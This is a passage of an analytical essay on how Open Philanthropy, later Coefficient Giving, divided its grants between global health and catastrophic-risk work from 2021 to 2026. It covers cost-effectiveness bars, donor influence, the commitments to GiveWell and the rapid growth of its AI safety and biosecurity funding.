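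Luke Muehlhauser's research on moral patienthood (which beings matter morally for their own sake) addressed how much animals should count. Its influence is better documented, through the moral weights that Oehlsen mentioned in the dispute over animals. These weights affected Open Philanthropy's estimates of what farm animal grants achieve, but because of the separate bars, they did not determine the size of the animal budget.

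On Berger's side, researchers could influence budgets more directly because causes that help people shared a unit of value. Peter Favaloro, a research fellow, and Berger explained the unit in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (November 2021). They compared each grant with a benchmark gift of one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They assumed that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone with a hundredth of the income. Their bar for grants was roughly 1,000 times the benefit of the benchmark gift, or "1,000x".

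They also doubled the value of a year of healthy life, from $50,000 to $100,000 in these units. Part of the evidence was a survey of families in rural Kenya and Ghana, whose answers implied that they valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Open Philanthropy did not want to move too far from GiveWell's values, and chose a round number because any precise one would have been fairly arbitrary.

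The framework had a documented effect on budgets. Favaloro and Berger attributed a substantial increase in funding for GiveWell's charities to growth in Open Philanthropy's assets and to the new bar, which was about 20% lower than the old one in comparable terms. Berger co-wrote the research and acted on it as an executive, so Favaloro's influence is hard to separate from his. The framework left the far future and farm animals to worldview diversification, so it could not determine how much either received.

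Favaloro also worked on the timing of grants. He found that opportunities in global health were getting worse faster than investments were growing, because the world was already dealing with the cheapest problems. This was a reason to give sooner, and Berger noted that doing so fitted the donors' plan to spend their fortune within their lifetimes.

Otis Reid managed research into new GHW causes. Open Philanthropy's job advertisement *Lead Researcher* credits his team's research with the addition of three: global aid advocacy, South Asian air quality, and support for the part of the effective altruism community that works on global health and wellbeing. Reid helped launch the first two, according to Coefficient Giving's *Otis Reid*. Oehlsen joined the same research team in April 2021 and rose to lead the whole portfolio. She described its method in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen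 2024), but the paper came out after the 2023 decisions, and her documented influence on those came through her role as an executive.

### The record to 2022

Through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding had gone to GHW causes and 30% to longtermist ones. In his 2018 plan, Karnofsky had expected at least half of the available capital to go to longtermist work. That share was of all the money the donors would eventually give, so it is not directly comparable with the 30% of funding through 2022. In 2018 staff had considered holding money in reserve for longtermist work, which they already thought was less ready for funding than the near-termist causes.

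Berger gave a similar explanation for the 70/30 record, saying that the size and number of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending. He had told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money". Moskovitz wrote in 2023 that longtermist spending had again been below its full theoretical budget in 2022.

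But the number of opportunities a funder finds depends partly on how many people it employs to look for them. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) admitted that he had hired too slowly on this side. Grantmaking there grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while programme staff only doubled. The organisation therefore caused some of the shortage itself, and the 70/30 division did not simply reflect how the leaders ranked the two portfolios.

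### Why Open Philanthropy reopened the question

At the end of 2022, staff began a review to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide funding between the two portfolios. The longtermist portfolio became Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) during 2023 because Open Philanthropy thought AI and pandemics threatened people alive today as well as future generations. Three changes had prompted the review or strengthened the case for it.

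The available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. A funder with less to spend must raise its bar for grants. Berger argued that this should reduce GHW spending more than GCR spending, because many GHW grants were only slightly above the bar, while GCR opportunities varied widely and some were far above it.

Suppose each portfolio has ten grants of equal size. Five of the GHW grants do 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the bar requires, and the other five do three times as much. All ten GCR grants do ten times as much as the bar requires. If the bar doubles, GHW loses half its grants and GCR loses none. The argument depends on the estimates for GCR, which are much less rigorous than those for global health. If staff have overestimated the best GCR grants, a higher bar should have eliminated some of those too.

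The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed another large funder, the Future Fund. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the fund, which supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. Staff had expected it to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. After the collapse, they cut their estimate of future funding for the field by more than half.

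Berger treated returns as logarithmic where he lacked better data. If the good done by total funding *F* is proportional to ln *F*, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to 1/*F*. When expected funding falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, the next dollar therefore does twice as much good, provided funders choose the best projects first. But under Karnofsky's 2016 assumption that ten times the money does twice the good, halving the money raises the value of the next dollar by only about 60%. Much of the increase also reversed an earlier mistake, because staff had marked down the value of their own GCR grants when they expected FTX money that never came.

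The last change was the rapid advance of AI, which Berger thought made its risks more important. New laws, international meetings and government AI safety institutes suggested that policy work could achieve more than before. The risks were now getting far more public attention, but he still saw little funding from other philanthropists for work on them.

### The decision and Karnofsky's departure

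Karnofsky announced in February 2023 that he would take leave from 8 March to work directly on AI safety, starting with standards to stop companies from building and deploying dangerous systems. He thought AI might transform the world within the decade, though he put the chance at no more than 50%. He had also wanted for years to build an organisation that could run without him, and he, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing how to do that since 2018.

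In the discussion below the announcement, a reader asked whether longtermist giving would fall with Berger in charge. Moskovitz replied that this was "one of the few decisions the 4 of us" (himself, Tuna, Berger and Karnofsky) had always made together. He thought they were underfunding existential risk "even without longtermism math", because FTX's money had gone and he now expected advanced AI sooner. He said the four mostly shared this view, and he expected spending to rise. The staff review would not finish for most of another year, but at least one of the donors it was meant to advise already favoured the direction it would take.

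His comment is also a reason to link portfolios less closely to worldviews. Someone who cares only about people alive today can support work on AI risk if the danger is near enough. A larger GCR budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean that longtermism has gained influence.

In July the board appointed Berger sole chief executive. Karnofsky became director of AI strategy, and Oehlsen took over GHW (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). Karnofsky left the staff in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about that, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company (Karnofsky 2024, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*). Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined that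 company, Anthropic, in January 2025.

The review favoured GCR even though the chief executive who oversaw the review had built the other portfolio. Berger reported in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years if it could find enough good grants. It had raised the bar for GCR grants after FTX collapsed and would not lower it just to spend more. Staff estimated that opportunities above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, fast enough to double in under two years, though there were early signs of a slowdown. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money to other work, and it had not decided which.

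The GHW bar rose from 1,100x–1,200x in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000x in 2023, so a grant had to save a year of healthy life for about $50. Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*: the fall in assets, the plan to spend less on GHW than they had expected, and the new causes researchers had found. By improving the alternatives to GiveWell's charities, Reid's team and others helped reduce the money those charities received.

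Most of the cut came from funding for GiveWell's recommendations. Open Philanthropy had given them $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, though it had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022. It now committed $300 million over the next three years, or $100 million a year, the same as in 2020. It planned to maintain or increase its own GHW programmes, including farm animal welfare.

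Berger and Oehlsen argued that GiveWell could absorb the loss because it expected $421 million from other donors in 2024, enough to cover many of its best opportunities. Its remaining projects, such as distributing medicines and bed nets, were close to the bar and could take large sums without becoming much less cost-effective, so a small change in the bar changed spending a lot. Open Philanthropy had also already committed about 75% of the money it planned to spend on its internal GHW programmes in 2024, which left less room to cut there.

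In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to lead its grants against lead poisoning, but it put off the search because the review had left the budget uncertain. The work got its own budget six months later, and Berger counted the delay as one of several mistakes in his handling of the issue. He expected to revisit the division between portfolios before the end of 2026.

One reader of the 2024 review thought the plan far too cautious about AI. The reader estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, less than 1% of the $20 billion or more that its donors could give. Doubling that spending would still leave it below 2%, even though many forecasters expected transformative AI within ten years. A staff member replied that the main limit was a lack of people to make the grants, and that the organisation still could not find as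 many qualified candidates as it wanted.

The reader pointed out that each employee could also give away more. The growth figures Berger reported imply that the GCR team had already done this, with grants per member of programme staff rising about three and a half times between 2019 and 2022. Berger believed the team had missed opportunities because it was too small, and he planned to hire ten to fifteen people from the current recruitment round, with more senior hires to follow.

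## The donors' closer role and the allocations of 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, when Berger announced the plan to double GCR spending, he also wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved. In the organisation's earliest days, staff emailed Tuna to get a grant approved. The donors' day-to-day involvement had risen and fallen since then, and Tuna in particular now wanted more of it. Berger expected that some decisions staff would recently have made on their own "will now reflect input from Cari and Dustin". He thought the two still deferred to staff about as much as they should.

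Good Ventures also withdrew from certain sub-causes in 2024. Such withdrawals directly limit which grants staff can make, because they need another donor to fund even the grants they rate highly in those areas.

Staff still had their own ways of dividing money within a portfolio. For 2024 they planned to let GHW programmes bid for funds beyond their core budgets, based on what each could achieve with the next dollar. The bidding covered only GHW, so it could not move money between global health and AI.

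### Donors with causes of their own

By 2024 Good Ventures was spending at close to the rate that would use up its founders' fortune in their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy therefore began to work seriously with other donors, who supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Open Philanthropy's first pooled fund, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, raised $104 million from the Gates Foundation, Good Ventures and others. The fund more than doubled philanthropic spending on lead poisoning in poorer countries.

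Most of these donors arrive with a cause in mind, which raises the problem of fungibility. If someone gives $10 million to fight lead poisoning and staff respond by moving $10 million of Good Ventures' money from lead to AI safety, the donor has in effect paid for AI safety. Berger thought it would be a disservice to treat partners' money as interchangeable, but he had no clear principles for preventing this beyond telling donors about the risks and any safeguards in their case. He concluded that the spread of grants across causes reflected "our leadership's unconstrained recommendations" less than it once had, though he said it had never reflected them perfectly.

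This makes the totals harder to interpret. If spending on lead rises, the leaders may have changed their minds about its importance, or a donor who cares about lead may have appeared. Outsiders also see less of the money, because Open Philanthropy generally left other donors' grants out of its public database.

Money from other donors more than doubled in 2025, and Berger said the organisation changed its name that November to reflect this growth. Coefficient Giving now organises its programmes as funds, and outside donors help finance some of them. In September 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving (2026) launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries adapt their health systems to falling aid, with money from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor.

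Oehlsen took over biosecurity in mid-2024. In March 2025 she became president and took over AI, and she now oversees all GCR work. Reid succeeded her as head of GHW. Tuna, previously president, became chair with the same responsibilities. Berger and Oehlsen, now the two most senior executives, both came from the GHW side.

Several researchers who had shaped the organisation's thinking about AI left in 2025, including Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith. Favaloro had moved from GHW research to lead grantmaking for technical AI safety. Berger wrote in March 2026 that the organisation increasingly needed researchers who could turn outside work on AI strategy into plans for grants, and that rebuilding such a team might be a priority that year.

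### How staff arrived at $175 million for GiveWell

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, up from $100 million a year. Its board approved the decision on 8 December, according to GiveWell. Good Ventures' assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023, and the donors wanted to give faster. Berger and Reid explained in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) how Coefficient Giving's staff had compared GiveWell's grants with their own.

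GiveWell and Coefficient Giving measure cost-effectiveness in different units, so staff needed a conversion rate. Researchers at each organisation estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving rated GiveWell's grants only 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. It rated its own grants roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did, because GiveWell was much more sceptical of policy and research projects with a low chance of success. In a similar exercise in 2022, that ratio had been only 1.27. Staff gave equal weight to both organisations' views and raised their adjustment in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6.

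They also learned that about 77% of the benefit of GiveWell's grants came from better health, not the 50% they had assumed. Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, so this raised the value of the grants too. The combined effect is

(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 1.44,

or an increase of 44%. A grant at GiveWell's expected margin, nine times as good as its benchmark, was now worth about 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's units, the same as the GHW bar. At the old rate it would have been worth about 1,400x and fallen well short.

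Research clearly affected the budget in this case, but the result depended on how staff chose to settle a threefold disagreement about their own work. GiveWell had also raised only $307 million from other donors in 2024, over a quarter less than it had projected, which left more good projects unfunded.

Berger thought "a modicum of worldview diversification" was a further reason to fund GiveWell, whose grants are safer and better supported by evidence than most of Coefficient Giving's. Reid disagreed because he thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already captured this benefit. Both expected GiveWell to receive a little over 10% of the year's giving, close to the share Karnofsky had proposed in 2018 for straightforward charity.

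### From $175 million to $4.5 billion

Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the commitment for 2026 to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributed the increase mainly to Coefficient Giving now expecting far more future money for global health, from both Good Ventures and others. Much of that money depended on what the announcement called "extremely volatile assets". Smith linked the expected growth in philanthropy mainly to the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told him that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion annually.

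A funder who expects others to spend heavily later has a reason to spend now, while the best projects still lack money. Suppose other funders will spend $1 billion on a field this year and $5 billion next year, and Coefficient Giving has $2 billion to add. Assume the good done each year is proportional to the logarithm of that year's total spending. If Coefficient Giving spends everything now, the yearly totals are $3 billion and $5 billion. If it spends $1 billion each year, they are $2 billion and $6 billion. Spending everything now does more good by ln(15/12), or about 0.22 units.

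But if the new money never arrives and other funders spend $1 billion in both years, spending everything early does about 0.29 units (ln(4/3)) less good than an even split. In this example, spending everything early is better only if the chance of the new money arriving is above about 56%. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the money might not come. It also hoped charities would use the early grants to hire and expand, so that they could handle larger sums later.

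Beliefs about AI affected the health budget in another way. If transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, the world may become so much richer that poor countries need less help, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Berger and Reid disagreed on how soon that might happen. The final reason was that Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving was now deferring to that preference more.

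Coefficient Giving had decided to spend faster, so it halved its GHW bar to about 1,000x, or one year of healthy life for $100. The new bar was equivalent to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell had lowered its own bar from eight times the benchmark to six earlier in the year, so GiveWell's weakest grants still looked about a third better than Coefficient Giving's. This gap was a reason to send GiveWell more of the GHW money, but not a reason to lower the bar.

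Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. On 30 November, however, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. The new commitments average $1.75 billion a year, well above the earlier $1 billion.

Reid wrote in November that the reasoning was largely the same as in July, when the donors' preference for faster giving had come third among the reasons. But he now wrote that the increase was "driven primarily by Dustin and Cari's wish" to give faster, and he presented the arguments about timing as reasons to think the wish made sense. This is the most direct published evidence that Tuna and Moskovitz determined the size of a budget.

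GiveWell will also have more control over the malaria money. Coefficient Giving previously made the grants itself on GiveWell's recommendation, but it will hand this money to GiveWell to distribute. Part of it will go through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, and can support only projects that meet GiveWell's bar.

### The growth in AI and biosecurity

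In March 2026, Berger warned that AI grants might not grow dramatically that year because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use larger sums later. By September, the grants were growing faster than in any plan he had published. Oehlsen reported in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that commitments in August alone came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

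| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | $100 million planned | $1 billion committed |

The AI and biosecurity figures for 2025 add up to $416 million, about 40% of a total slightly above $1 billion, compared with about 30% for GCR causes through 2022. Coefficient Giving has said that it is significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare in 2026, but did not give a figure.

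The totals for 2026 are less certain. In September Smith said Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion, but Berger told him that it had already spent more than twice as much as "last year". The commitments to AI and GiveWell alone come to $2 billion, though some of that money will be paid out over several years.

Oehlsen argued for moving quickly on AI because she thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years and wanted strong organisations in place before new donors arrived. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved a $10 million grant to help him set up an institute.

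A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Grantmakers therefore have more freedom over individual grants than in 2018, when Karnofsky and Tuna reviewed them. However, the donors have become more involved in how much the organisation spends overall.

Berger had expected to revisit the division between GHW and GCR before the end of 2026. Both have since received several times as much money, but Coefficient Giving has not attributed any of these increases to such a review. In March Berger wrote that the organization still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". But with nearly every fund growing, he wanted staff to think less about small trade-offs and more about ambitious projects. Moskovitz also said budgets were rising in every category in 2026.

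### Objections to the $1 billion decision

Some critics thought that over ten years a dollar spent on AI, biosecurity or American democracy would do far more good than one spent on global health. Others replied that Coefficient Giving had much more to give and was not cutting those causes to pay for GiveWell. That is true of the current budgets, but money spent on bed nets in 2026 can't be spent on AI in 2028. A better reply is that staff time limits the growth of AI grants more than money does, as Oehlsen acknowledged. Coefficient Giving could send GiveWell $1 billion with little extra work.

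Neither reply compares what the two causes achieve. Berger and Reid justified GiveWell's share using bars that apply only within GHW, so those figures don't resolve the objection for a critic who rejects worldview diversification.

Critics also doubted that GiveWell could spend so much money well. GiveWell reported raising $616 million in 2025 and directing $427 million. Berger and Reid had themselves expected in December that practical constraints would probably keep GiveWell from spending even the original $175 million within the year. By 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving had made about $373 million in grants on GiveWell's recommendation, a little over a third of the new commitment.

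Defenders answered that GiveWell had found more projects once it expected more money. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported that GiveWell had committed over $400 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and forecast about $1 billion for the year. Earlier in the year, many observers had assumed a limit of $500 million to $600 million. A large grant can also change the pace quickly. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) supplied $212 million of a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest in its history.

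The other main worry was concentration, because when one evaluator's method directs so much of the money, a mistake in it affects the whole field. Critics feared that large international charities would absorb most of the funds because they can expand fastest, while small organisations with new ideas lost staff to them. They also warned that pressure to spend quickly could weaken checks on whether programmes work as well in practice as on paper. One critic who made the argument about concentration disclosed a role in another global health fund, which would benefit if donors looked beyond GiveWell.

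GiveWell and Coefficient Giving judge some work very differently, as their threefold disagreement over policy and research grants shows. Coefficient Giving's own GHW programmes therefore provide some protection against GiveWell's mistakes, but $4.5 billion over three years will depend on GiveWell's judgement.

In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving agreed that the field should depend less on any single funder, including itself. It invited proposals for new funds, each with one manager responsible for a particular problem, and offered from $200,000 to more than $50 million to start or expand them. It would favour funds that could eventually use at least $100 million from other donors. These funds could bring in different judgements, but Coefficient Giving will choose which ones to support.

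### Shares in AI companies for malaria nets

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and may receive shares in return. In October 2026 it made it standard practice to donate those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, the bed-net charity from Karnofsky's 2016 example. It does this to keep its AI policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies. The charity does not expect cash from the shares for some time, and their value is uncertain.

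The practice moves money between causes without comparing them. If a $10 million investment in an AI security company produces shares worth $30 million, a strict system of buckets would return the $30 million to GCR work. Under the new practice, the money pays for bed nets, however urgent AI safety has become by then. Karnofsky's deals between worldviews were supposed to leave each side better off by its own standards. In this case, GCR work loses the return on its investments in exchange for credibility, which is valuable to a funder trying to influence AI policy but hard to measure in dollars.

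The practice covers only shares that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments. It does not apply to donors who made their money at AI companies, although Coefficient Giving may later advise many of them. Smith called the organisation a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for the new philanthropy, but Berger told him that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".
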